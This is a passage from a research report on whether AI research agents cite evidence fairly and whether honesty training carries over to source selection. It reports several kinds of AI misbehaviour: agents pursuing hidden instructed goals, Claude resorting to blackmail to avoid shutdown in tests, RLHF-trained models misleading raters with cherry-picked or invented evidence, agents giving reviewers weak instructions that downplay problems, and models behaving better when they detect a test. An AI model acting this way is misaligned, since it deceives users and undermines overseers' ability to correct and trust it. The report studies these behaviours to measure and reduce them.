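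Xiao and Yu tried telling agents to look for counter-evidence and got mixed results. In some cases agents opened opposing documents more often but became less accurate, while in others accuracy improved with little change in what they opened.

### Testing a guess

Psychologists have studied the same habit in people. In 1960, Peter Wason told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and let them test other sets of three to find it. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" might test 8, 10, 12. The answer is yes, which fits the guess but also many other rules. Testing 1, 2, 3 is more useful, because a yes would rule out the guess. The answer is again yes, because the rule was that the numbers increase.

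Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave language models a similar game with up to 45 turns, and counted how often a model tested numbers that its own guess ruled out:

ratio = tests that the current guess rules out / tests that fit the current guess

Gemini 2.5 Pro found the rule in 73% of games and ran about two tests against its guess for every three in favour, a ratio of 0.66. Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode on, found the rule in 41% of games and had a ratio of 0.14. Models with higher ratios tended to succeed more often. Letting a model reason at length raised its success rate but not its ratio.

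Jhaveri and colleagues then gave the models two instructions that had helped people. One was to build each test as the opposite of the last in some respect. The other was to keep track of two rules at once, the hidden rule and its complement. Their main result is a rise in the success rate from 42% to 56%, but those averages match only the six set-ups in which the models reasoned before answering. For the five without reasoning, the average rose from 19% to 25% with the first instruction and fell to 13% with the second. A prompt to look for counterexamples therefore seems to help only if the model can make use of it.

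Looking for cases that fit a theory can show that the theory is wrong. Suppose an agent believes that magnesium helps everyone sleep, when it helps only people with a deficiency. An ordinary search for magnesium trials will expose the error, because some will have failed. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this objection, and their game uses mostly broad rules, for which testing exceptions works best. A number game is also very different from a literature search, so their study is better evidence of a general tendency than of how any research agent behaves.

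### One-sided reports

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested nine commercial answer engines and deep-research tools with 303 questions, and reported the results as of 27 August 2025. Of the questions, 168 came from a debate website, and many of these took a side, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?". Experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology supplied the other 135.

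The audit splits each answer into statements. A language model then judges whether each statement is for or against the position in the question, and which of the listed pages support it. The audit calculates eight measures from these judgments. GPT-5 gives the cleanest comparison between ordinary and deep-research modes, because the audit covered it in both.

| Measure | GPT-5 with search | GPT-5 Deep Research |
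|---|---|---|
| Debate answers without statements on both sides | 69.7% | 54.7% |
| Debate answers that are one-sided and worded with top confidence | 16.4% | 15.2% |
| Statements relevant to the question | 41.1% | 87.5% |
| Listed sources that the answer never cites | 51.7% | 0.0% |
| Relevant statements that no listed source supports | 58.9% | 12.5% |
| Listed sources needed to support the answer | 32.8% | 87.5% |
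| Citations that support their statement | 31.4% | 79.1% |
| Supporting sources that the answer cites where it could | 17.9% | 87.5% |

Deep research greatly improved citations but improved balance much less. Even the 15-point fall in one-sided answers may overstate the gain in balance, because an answer counts as balanced if it contains a single opposing sentence. Deep-research reports averaged about 142 statements, compared with 35 for ordinary search, so they had about four times as many chances to include an opposing sentence.

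The other deep-research tools were more one-sided than GPT-5's. You.com and Perplexity each scored 63.1% for one-sidedness, Gemini 80.1%, and Microsoft Copilot's Think Deeper mode 94.8%. Perplexity's tool was still less one-sided than its ordinary mode, which scored over 83% and nearly always sounded very confident. Listing more sources didn't reliably make reports more balanced, since Gemini averaged 33 sources per report and GPT-5 only 18.

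Some figures on sources deserve caution. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues report that 97.5% of relevant statements from Perplexity's deep-research mode were not supported by any listed source, but also that 58% of its citations were accurate. These figures are hard to reconcile. The language model's judgements of support also correlated only moderately with human judgements (0.62).

For example, GPT-5 Deep Research argued for a ban on bottled water when asked why it should be banned, and against one when asked why it should not be. In the second answer, it reported that one university had thrown away 8.5% more plastic bottles after a ban. It also cited research that bottled water has the smallest environmental footprint of any packaged drink, which may be true but excludes tap water from the comparison.

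Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to put pleasing its user ahead of accuracy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) also counts it as sycophancy when a model leaves out caveats or other views because raising them would be uncomfortable. But someone who asks why bottled water should be banned may want only that side, perhaps to prepare for a debate. One-sidedness is more clearly a fault when the question concerns a fact or the report reads like a general assessment. The audit examined finished answers, so it can't show whether the agent never searched for the other side or read it and left it out.

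### When the documents disagree

A different experiment removes the search stage by handing the model documents that already conflict. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, split an answer into single claims and label every document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. Their main score is:

conflict score = claims that some documents support and others contradict / all claims

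Many fact-checking measures pass a claim if any document supports it, so an answer could get a perfect score while ignoring half its sources. A claim can still score well under the conflict score if it includes the disagreement. In September 2025, Perplexity answered "Should we all get vaccinated?" by recommending vaccination for everyone, although some of the documents it retrieved contradicted this. A sentence recommending vaccination for most people, with exceptions such as severe allergies, would have been consistent with all of them.

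Liu and colleagues gave three models conflicting web pages on 100 contested topics and asked for a three-paragraph report on each. About half of the claims in the reports had documents both for and against them (51.3% for GPT-5.4 Mini and 53.9% for Qwen3-32B). Detailed instructions to hedge and point out conflicts hardly changed these shares, which became 50.2% for GPT-5.4 Mini and 55.8% for Qwen3-32B.

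This probably makes the models look worse than they were. If a report states that "one study found a benefit" and then that "another found none", each claim can count as conflicted even though the report as a whole is fair. Liu and colleagues suggest this is one reason the instructions seemed to have so little effect. The models' claims also mostly agreed with the majority of their documents. Based on the published averages, at most about a third of the documents that took a position on a typical conflicted claim contradicted it. Due weight allows a report to state the majority view, but a minority of that size usually deserves a mention.

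Pointing out specific conflicts improved accuracy more than general advice did. On a test of common misconceptions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 84.9% with ordinary search results, 86.8% with an instruction to attend to the evidence, and 89.0% when it tried again with a list of the conflicts in its first answer. A second attempt could also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. When asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore, a model correctly answered that only importing and selling it are illegal, then changed its answer because several official-looking pages contradicted it.

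### Famous papers and retracted ones

An agent that looks for opposing scholarly studies may still favour well-known papers. Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, removed the references from recent machine-learning papers and asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 to suggest replacements. The models preferred highly cited papers even more than the human authors had, after the researchers allowed for factors such as year and venue. A 2025 follow-up, *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, found the same preference in 274,951 references that GPT-4o suggested for 10,000 papers across many fields.

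Famous papers are often famous for good reason, and a reader new to a subject may want them. But a model may cite a well-known positive study and omit a later failure to repeat it. These models also worked from memory. A research agent that searches a good academic index could do better, or worse if the index ranks papers by citations.

Citing a retracted paper is a clearer fault, unless the answer mentions the retraction. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini to assess each of 217 retracted or otherwise discredited articles 30 times. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or a relevant error.

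That model couldn't look anything up, but tools that could search had trouble too. In June 2025, *MIT Technology Review* tested four research tools with questions based on 21 retracted medical papers. According to its *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025), Elicit cited 5 of them, Perplexity 11, Ai2's ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, all without noting the retractions. Consensus then added better retraction data, and in August it cited only 5. The quick improvement suggests much of the problem was in the index rather than in the model's judgement, so the June figures are a poor guide to the same tools today.

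### Compared with a human researcher

The best recent evidence on how agents compare with professionals comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tests models on its own work and grades them as it would an employee. Six models attempted 11 tasks in the October round (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on open-ended ones.

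In one failure from that round, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Raising the limit and rerunning the test would have shown the mistake, but Astra accepted the first explanation.

The November round covered newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and miss the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem when an agent has to decide whether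 its own conclusion needs another search.

Epoch's standard is demanding, and most people looking something up don't meet it either. Someone with ten minutes may open two links, and Leung and Urminsky's participants chose search terms that suited what they already believed. An agent can read dozens of pages in ten minutes, and with little extra effort it can run the opposite search or hand that search to a second agent. In the British trials described earlier, people who researched political topics with a chatbot ended up as well informed as those who used a search engine. So an agent could well be fairer than a hurried person, especially when the person has no theory to suggest to it.

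The number of pages is a weak argument for this, though, because a slanted query mostly returns more pages on the same side. Existing comparisons with people also measure other things. Epoch grades the quality of finished work, and the British trials measured belief in particular claims. In Wason's game, 21 of 29 people eventually found the rule, but the version for models used different rules and conditions. A closer comparison would give an agent and a trained researcher the same question from a published systematic review and count how many of the studies on each side they found.

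## Does training a model to speak honestly make it select honestly?

Developers already train models to make honest statements, and it would be convenient if that training also made them choose sources fairly. Researchers call it transfer when training on one kind of task changes behaviour on another. The obvious test is to train a model only on honest statements and compare the sources it picks before and after. A limited literature search found no such experiment, although one may exist.

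The evidence is therefore indirect. The most relevant study trained a model to admit mistakes and then gave it a biased choice to make.

### Admitting a biased choice

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. The model's first answer was wrong in half of them. A user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model always replied honestly.

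The researchers then gave the model much longer tasks, lasting 20 to 150 turns. In one, it had to book flights for people visiting a conference. Its system prompt also included instructions to book only American Airlines, although those flights cost far more, and to keep this secret. The task resembles citing studies because the model picks from many options for someone who sees only the result, and every flight it books is real.

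After each task, the researchers asked the model whether it had a hidden goal. They scored its replies with a standard measure:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of confessions that were true, and recall is the share of hidden goals that the model confessed to. Across four tasks, the average score was 0 for the original model, which never confessed, and 0.98 for the retrained one.

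However, the retrained model kept pursuing its hidden goals, and Li and colleagues found no significant change in how often it achieved them. With 20 runs per task, they could have missed a modest change, but there is no evidence that the model made fairer bookings after it was trained to be honest about them.

This is the best available reason to doubt that honest speech leads to honest selection, though it isn't a strong one. The bias came from an instruction, so the model was partly doing as it was told. The training was also unusual because it taught the model to give some wrong answers and then admit them. Training a model to answer honestly the first time might affect its choices more.

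Some of the confessions may reflect weaker obedience to the order to keep quiet rather than greater honesty. When a system prompt conflicted with a user's instructions, the original model followed the system prompt 72% of the time and the retrained model 61%. Li and colleagues doubt that weaker obedience was the main cause, and the retrained model still pursued the goals set in the same prompt as the order to keep quiet.

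A readiness to confess would still be useful in an answer engine, because a user who asked whether it had left out contrary studies would be more likely to get an honest answer. But the model has to be able to report its choices accurately, and models' stated source preferences don't always match their actual ones. The user also has to ask the right question. Models confessed less often when asked about harm than when asked about hidden goals, partly because an overpriced flight, like a one-sided list of magnesium studies, isn't obviously harmful.

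### Teaching the reasons

Anthropic's work on Claude gives more hope for transfer, although it began with a failure. Nearly all the training meant to prevent harmful behaviour in Claude 4 used conversations without tools. That had been enough when people mostly used models for chat, but in fictional tests where Claude acted as an agent, it sometimes resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute most of this behaviour to gaps in the training. A research agent also uses tools to search, so its good behaviour in conversation may be weak evidence of how it behaves when searching.

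The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down similar temptations, which cut the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Training on examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values cut the rate to about 3%.

Training on a much smaller set of ordinary conversations worked just as well. In these conversations, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, without using tools or facing a dilemma of its own. This training also improved the model's results in a broader automated audit, but training on scenarios close to the test did not.

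Training a model on what it says can change what it does, at least for serious misconduct. The tests covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, but not choosing sources. That is a big gap, because someone can recognize blackmail from a single email but can only tell that a selection of studies is unfair by comparing it with the studies left out.

The quality of the advice also mattered a lot. Claude had rewritten each reply to better fit Anthropic's constitution, and without that step the misconduct rate was 19%. A developer who collects honest answers without thinking much about the reasons in them may get far less transfer.

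Other findings on how far such training spreads are mixed. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports an early negative result. Midtraining is an extra stage between a model's general training on text and its later training in how to respond. The documents used in this study described AIs behaving well or badly. Those about bad behavior made the model behave worse in situations close to the ones described, but the effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. On more realistic tests, the good and bad documents led to similar scores.

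Kutasov and colleagues had more success with documents about Claude's constitution and stories of well-behaved AIs. The benefits survived later training. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, so it is hard to tell why their results differ.

Training a model to speak honestly may not make it select honestly, because the same examples can teach different lessons. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which description of their intended behaviour they had been trained on first. Examples of honest answers might likewise teach one model to avoid false sentences and another to avoid leaving people with a false impression, and only the second lesson applies to how a model selects sources.

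*Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) found that training a model for a specialist field can make it less honest. The model can still detect the limits of its knowledge, but gets worse at expressing them. A company that trains an honest model further to search the web should therefore recheck its honesty afterwards.

### Warnings from the first systems that cited sources

Concern about cherry-picking goes back to some of the first language models trained to browse and cite. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to search Bing, open pages, save quotations and use them to write an answer. People demonstrated the task about 6,000 times and compared about 21,500 pairs of answers. The researchers used the comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts people's ratings. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one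 with the highest predicted rating. Raters preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time.

This training rewarded some aspects of source selection, because raters saw the quotations and considered whether the sources were trustworthy. But they didn't have to do their own research, which Nakano and colleagues thought would be difficult and subjective. Raters could therefore penalize WebGPT for using a bad source, but they would rarely know if it had ignored a good one.

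Nakano and colleagues acknowledged that their method gave models an incentive to "cherry-pick references" that raters would find convincing, whether or not the selection was fair to the evidence. They expected this to get worse with more capable models and more contentious questions.

Keeping the best of 64 attempts can produce a one-sided answer even if the model has no bias. Take the ten studies again, four positive and six negative, and suppose that each attempt cites three at random. Only one attempt in 30 will cite three positive studies. But the chance that at least one of 64 attempts does so is

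1 − (29/30)⁶⁴ ≈ 0.89

If raters like a clear, unanimous yes, and the reward model has learned this, it will usually find and pick such an answer. Every statement in that answer can be true. The 89% figure shows how much a small preference can influence the choice when there are many answers to choose from, but it isn't a forecast, because real attempts aren't random and raters may have other tastes.

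Early evidence of a problem was limited. WebGPT usually accepted the assumptions built into a question. To test this, Nakano and colleagues wrote sceptical, neutral and believing questions about 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions. The believing questions seemed to produce more inaccurate answers, but the sample was small, and the wording did not clearly change which side the answers took.

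A few months later, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz et al., 2022) described GopherCite, a similar DeepMind system that backed each answer with a quotation. Software ensured that the quoted words appeared in the source, and raters judged whether the answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. The reward model received the quotation GopherCite had chosen but not the rest of the document, so it could not compare the two and penalize a misleading extract.

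Menick and colleagues also warned about cherry-picking. They gave the example of a study that looks convincing to someone who doesn't know that several others failed to replicate it. The magnesium answer has a similar problem.

GopherCite also showed that requiring a citation can itself bias an answer. On questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% both true and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues point out that a true answer is hard to support if no page states that Red Bull can't make wings grow. Unpublished scientific findings pose the same problem, because a system that must quote something will favour published claims.

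WebGPT did better on the same set of questions, with 54% of its answers both true and informative. It wrote its own search queries, and its raters considered how trustworthy the sources were. GopherCite passed the user's question to Google and used the results without checking whether they were trustworthy. Those differences may have helped WebGPT, but the two systems also used different underlying models.

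### What training for approval did

Two later studies measured the effects of training that rewards a model for pleasing people. Neither involved honesty training, so neither can show that training a model to speak honestly fails to make it select sources honestly. They are still relevant because ordinary preference training also affects how a model presents evidence, and honesty training may have to overcome those effects.

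Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave a small Llama model two-choice questions about long passages. The model chose an answer and argued for it. Human evaluators then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could read the passage and earned a bonus for being correct.

One version of the training used a reward model built from ratings on Chatbot Arena (now LMArena). After that training, the share of the model's answers that evaluators approved rose by 9.4 percentage points, although its accuracy barely improved. Evaluators approved 70.2% of its wrong answers, up from 46.7%. The trained model's tactics included defending wrong answers with fragments picked from the passage and with evidence it had made up.

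The evaluators could have caught the selective quotation, since they had the whole passage. But the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or somewhat under 4,000 words, far more than most people can read in three minutes. Someone rating an answer engine usually has even less to go on, because the uncited pages aren't shown.

When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for correct answers, it became more accurate, and its remaining errors misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from what the training rewarded, not from reinforcement learning itself.

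The other study, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, used a simulated shop. A user wanted a product with a certain feature but could see only the prices. The assistant had information that the cheapest product had the feature, information that it didn't, or no information either way. After training for immediate user satisfaction, a Llama model claimed that the product had the feature much more often:

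| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed it after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product had it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The model didn't seem to have become more confused about the products. Liang and colleagues estimated its beliefs separately, by asking multiple-choice questions and reading off the probabilities it gave to the answers. They then calculated what they call the Bullshit Index:

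index = 1 − |correlation between what the model believes and what it claims|

An index score near 0 means that claims closely follow beliefs (or systematically reverse them), and a score near 1 means that they are almost unrelated. The index rose from 0.38 to 0.67. It measures indifference to truth in statements well, but it could miss paltering, because a model that claimed only what it believed, but selected those claims to mislead, could score close to 0.

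Liang and colleagues measured paltering separately and reported that it increased by 57.8% in the shop. On their scale of how well users' decisions turned out, paltering was associated with a loss of 0.49 before training and 0.89 afterwards, which made it the most harmful of the four kinds of misleading language they studied.

The paltering figures are less certain than the ones in the table because another language model did the labelling, and people labelling the same kind of text often disagreed with each other. The increase was much smaller on two broader sets of questions, at 7.9% and 4.1%, so even paltering seems to have spread only weakly beyond shopping.

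Both studies used models that are very weak by today's standards. The same incentive still exists wherever users reward an answer without checking its sources, and people's choices on LMArena showed no clear link to the quality of the news outlets cited.

### Why honesty might stop at the sentence

Training the language model can't fully control source selection, because even a perfectly honest model can't cite a trial that the retriever or reranker never passed to it. This limits how much honesty in speech can carry over to selection but doesn't rule it out, since the model can run another search.

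A second difficulty is that leaving out a source asserts nothing, so it can't breach the definition of honesty in *Truthful AI*. Honesty tests often miss omissions too. For example, *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) checks whether models under pressure contradict their beliefs, so a model could do very well on it and still cite only one side.

Experiments on source preference show that a model can speak honestly without selecting honestly. In *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026), an agent sees two search results and picks one to present, while the researchers swap the names of the sources and keep the content fixed. The agent need not assert anything to the user, so it could favour one publisher every time without making a false statement.

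The rater's limited view is probably the most serious obstacle, because training can't reliably reward a fair selection if the rater can't tell it from an unfair one.

Honesty training could make selection worse. Suppose a rater has a 5% chance of marking each sentence in an answer as unsupported. A three-sentence answer then has a 14% chance of at least one mark, and an eight-sentence answer has a 34% chance. Explaining why studies disagree takes more sentences than reporting three that agree, so a model penalized only for errors may learn to leave the disagreement out. Raters who also reward completeness would push the model toward including it, as WebGPT's instructions did to some extent. No study described here measures which effect is stronger.

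### Why it might spread

The best argument for transfer is that honest statements and fair selection can serve the same aim, which is not to mislead the reader. A model with that aim has the same reason to cite the six negative studies as it has not to invent a study. If it avoids false sentences only because training penalized them, it has no particular reason to cite those studies.

The advice conversations make this more plausible, because they taught Claude why some actions were better, and that training worked even in situations unlike the examples. Anthropic's constitution also rules out misleading people through selective framing, so a model that had absorbed its reasoning would already have been taught that true statements can mislead.

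Tendencies in how a model reports its work may also spread to how it acts. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AIs that start other agents to review their work and sometimes give them instructions that lead to a much less serious review. The post tentatively attributes this to a learned tendency to play down problems. If that is right, a research agent might also give weak instructions to a second agent whose job is to look for contrary evidence. By the same mechanism, a habit of disclosing problems could lead to tougher reviews and fairer searches. The post is one practitioner's account and concerns reviews of work rather than sources, so it is much weaker evidence than a controlled experiment.

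Training a model to speak honestly could also improve its selection indirectly, through confidence. Speaking honestly includes expressing appropriate confidence, which a model can't do about magnesium if it has read only three favourable studies. In the ten-study example, its confidence would be 0.93 when the full evidence supports 0.16. If training scored its confidence against the best available answer, the model would score better by searching more widely or by admitting how little it had read. Wen and colleagues' success with rewarding correctness gives this idea some support.

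But such a reward requires someone to know the right answer, which is possible for only some questions. It also requires more of the model than honesty in the ordinary sense, because a model that reads a slanted set of studies and sincerely reports its conclusion is honest even though the conclusion is wrong.

The difference between belief and truth also mattered in *Spilling the Beans*. In one variation, Li and colleagues used difficult questions to which GPT-4.1 consistently gave the same wrong answers. Training it to make admissions that matched the truth but contradicted its beliefs mostly removed the wider gain in honesty, while training it to make admissions that matched its beliefs restored much of that gain. So the training seems to have strengthened the link between what the model believes and what it admits. That would help when a model knows its selection is slanted, but would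 do little when a badly worded search has given it a mistaken belief.

Transfer therefore depends on several steps, and researchers have tested only some of them.

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Honesty about simple facts spreads to long tasks with tools | Li and colleagues found that it did, for admitting hidden goals |
| Training in conversation changes what a model does as an agent | Kutasov and colleagues found that it did, for serious misconduct |
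| An honesty-trained model notices when its own sources are one-sided | No test found |
| Having noticed, it searches again or cites the other side | No test found; admitting the airline bias did not stop the biased bookings |
| The missing evidence reaches the model when it searches again | Depends on the index, retriever and reranker, which honesty training doesn't change |

The third step may be harder than it looks, because Claude Opus 4.5 usually did not flag an impossible statistic in the middle of a conversation, even though it always flagged the same mistake in isolation. A one-sided set of sources is harder to spot than such an error, because each source may be sound.

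Honesty training seems more likely to make a model disclose a bias it knows about than to remove the bias. If it also improves selection, it should help most when the model has read the studies with negative results and is deciding whether to cite them, and least when its searches never found them.

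## How can source selection be tested and trained directly?

An auditor can rarely see the full pool of candidate sources on the live web, but a tester can avoid this problem by building the pool and giving it to the model.

### A test with a known pool

For a question like the magnesium one, the tester could write twenty short study reports about an invented supplement, so the model can't answer from memory. The studies are all of the same size and quality, but four found a benefit and sixteen found no clear effect. The tester shuffles the reports, gives them all to the model, and tells it to write a short answer citing exactly four.

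A proportional selection would include 0.8 positive studies, so the closest the model can get is one. A simple score compares the citations with the pool:

lean = share of cited studies that are positive − share of the pool that is positive

An answer that cites two positive studies and two negative ones has a lean of 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3. That could reflect a preference for positive results or a habit of showing both sides. Results for a model that picks its four studies at random show that it could also be luck.

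| Positive studies cited | Lean | How often random picks give this |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.20 | 37.6% |
| 1 | +0.05 | 46.2% |
| 2 | +0.30 | 14.9% |
| 3 | +0.55 | 1.3% |
| 4 | +0.80 | 0.02% |

Random picks include two or more positive studies in about one in six answers, so one such answer proves very little. Over fifty such pools, random picks would include about 40 positive studies out of 200, with a standard deviation of about five. A model that cited 60 would be almost four standard deviations above that average, which luck could not plausibly explain.

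The total can still hide a serious fault. Suppose a model cites four positive studies in ten of its answers and none in the other forty. Its total is also 40 and its average lean is zero, but the research looks unanimous to every reader. The tester should therefore also average the size of the lean, ignoring its sign. That figure is 0.32 for this model, 0.15 for random picks, and 0.05 for a model that always cites one positive study and three negative ones.

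Half of the pools should reverse the proportions, with sixteen positive studies and four negative. A model that favours positive studies will lean positive in both types of pool. A model that always cites two studies from each side will lean +0.3 in one type and −0.3 in the other. Those scores would cancel out in an average, so the tester has to report the two types separately.

Once the basic version works, the tester can vary the quality of the studies. If ten of the sixteen negative studies used a dose too small to have an effect, only four positive and six negative studies remain informative, and a fair set of four should include one or two positive ones. A model that only counts papers would not adjust its selection.

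Parts of this design already exist. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) describes health questions with pools of ten text segments, either eight helpful and two harmful or the reverse. In the mostly helpful pools, the helpful segments also came first, so their position could explain some of their influence. The tester should therefore shuffle the segments. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) describes evidence sets for 101 claims and 138 questions, fixed before any model saw them. Adding copies of the same evidence changed the results enough that all eight combinations of model and dataset failed a test for unchanged results. A fixed pool should therefore include some duplicates, such as a press release about one of the studies.

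A pool of twenty tidy reports may look like a test, and models can behave better when they recognize one. Shi and colleagues describe research in which models did this without prompting, and larger models did it more often. Hiding the pools among ordinary tasks would make the test harder to recognize.

### Measuring transfer

The same pools could show whether honesty training carries over to source selection. The tester runs a model on the pools, trains it to make honest statements without giving it any sources to choose from, and then runs it on them again. A second copy of the model gets an equal amount of training on unrelated material, in case further training of any kind changes the results.

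Each answer gets two scores. The statement score measures whether each sentence is true and whether the model's confidence fits everything it has read. A model that has read all twenty reports has no good reason to believe that the supplement works, so it loses marks for saying that it does, whichever studies it cites. The selection score is the lean. An answer could get a good statement score and a bad selection score if it correctly said that the supplement probably doesn't work but linked to three studies that found it did.

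A model's expressed confidence should be tested while it has source documents to draw on. Huang and colleagues found that tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5% of GPT-4o-mini's text without web search and 1.5% with it. Some of that drop may be justified, since a search can settle a doubt, but a model that learned to express uncertainty honestly in conversations without sources might not do so once it has sources to quote.

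Detecting an improvement takes more pools than detecting a bias. Suppose the model cites 60 positive studies over 50 pools before training and 52 afterwards. If its answers vary about as much as random picks do, and independently in the two runs, the difference of 8 is about one standard deviation and could easily be luck. With 500 pools, the same improvement would be a fall from 600 to 520, which is more than three standard deviations. If a small experiment found no transfer, that would therefore be only weak evidence that there was none.

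If, in a large experiment, the statements improve but the lean stays the same, the honesty training hasn't transferred. If the statements don't improve either, the training has failed, and the result doesn't show whether successful training would transfer.

A harder version puts the twenty reports behind a small search tool, so that the model has to write queries and decide when to stop. *SEEDS* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has a useful setup for this, in which each search returns ten documents as short previews and the agent picks which to open in full. A tester could then see whether the model never found the negative studies, saw their previews but didn't open them, or read them but didn't cite them. In the *SEEDS* experiments, agents answered better while opening fewer documents, but the questions had one right answer. On a disputed question, opening fewer documents could cause the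 model to miss contrary evidence.

### What existing tests cover

Shi and colleagues' taxonomy of deception lists this fault as "real sources used selectively", but none of the 50 benchmarks in their survey tests for it. The three on citations test for invented or incorrect references. The nine that touch on omission cover topics such as unstated doubts, concealed goals and bargaining. Shi and colleagues recommend pairing every test of factual claims with one that checks whether the model reported all the relevant facts. A fixed pool makes that practical, because the tester knows what those facts are.

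Software can also help find omissions. The method in *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) changes one fact in a source document and measures how much less probable the same summary becomes. The probability should drop if the summary included the fact, so if it hardly changes, the summary probably left the fact out. For source selection, it is harder to decide which facts deserved inclusion, which the paper treats as a separate task.

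AI companies' own tests of political bias measure one-sidedness. OpenAI's October 2025 test has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with each topic worded from five political positions. GPT-5 grades the answers on five kinds of bias. One is asymmetric coverage, emphasizing one legitimate view or omitting others when the user hasn't requested a single side. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Among older models, the worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Asymmetric coverage was among the three most common faults.

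OpenAI left web search out of the evaluation because search involves separate systems for retrieval and source selection. This is reasonable for keeping the test manageable, but it excludes most of what an answer engine does. The grader also has no pool of candidate sources to compare with, so an answer could give each side a paragraph, support one with the best available study and the other with a weak blog post, and still look balanced.

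Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that make similar requests from opposing political sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the two answers match in depth, engagement and strength of evidence, whether each acknowledges the other side, and whether the model refused. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The choice of grader seems to matter little, since GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet's judgements of even-handedness 92% of the time, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time.

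A model can be even-handed in this sense and still give very one-sided answers. If it argued equally well for whichever side the user asked about, as in the bottled-water example, it would score highly, but each user would get only half the evidence. Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged opposing views in only 35% of its responses. The measure also works badly where the evidence favours one side, because making the evidence in both answers look equally strong would mean understating one case or overstating the other. Anthropic acknowledges that other measures might give quite different results.

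### Balancing what the model reads

The most direct remedy is to change which documents the model sees. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this on 210 controversial questions in *Factual Yet One-Sided*. They planted accurate but one-sided documents until these made up about 19% of the debate documents on a typical topic. A small program then labelled the top 20 search results as for, against or neutral, and gave the model two for, two against and one neutral. If a side had too few documents, the program searched as far as the fiftieth result.

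Another model scored each answer +1 if it supported the proposition, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it was neutral. The table gives the averages for Claude Opus 4.8.

| Documents the model received | Supporting documents planted | Opposing documents planted |
|---|---|---|
| Top five results | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| Top five, plus an instruction to weigh both sides | +0.256 | −0.291 |
| Five at random from the top 20 | +0.330 | −0.234 |
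| Five that differed most in content while still relevant | +0.197 | −0.148 |
| Two for, two against, one neutral | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| The same quota, plus the instruction | +0.024 | +0.019 |

The quota produced most of the effect, and the instruction alone produced little. Choosing documents for variety let in fewer planted documents than the quota did, but left a stronger lean when the planted documents were on the opposing side. Articles that make different arguments can still all reach the same conclusion.

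The labelling took about a tenth of a second on a graphics chip, so computing time is not a major obstacle. Errors are a bigger one, since in roughly a quarter of the questions the program mislabelled at least one of the five chosen documents, usually by confusing "for" with "against". An average near zero also doesn't mean that each answer was balanced, because answers that lean strongly in opposite directions cancel out.

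The largest drawback is the quota. Yang and colleagues tested it only on questions without an accepted answer, where choosing two sources for each side is defensible. Applied to the pool of twenty supplement studies, the same rule would select two positive studies and two negative ones. On vaccines and autism, a system following it would search as far as the fiftieth result to find someone who believes in the link. A product would first have to classify each question as open or settled, and treating a settled question as open would automatically produce false balance.

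### Training away the pull of repetition

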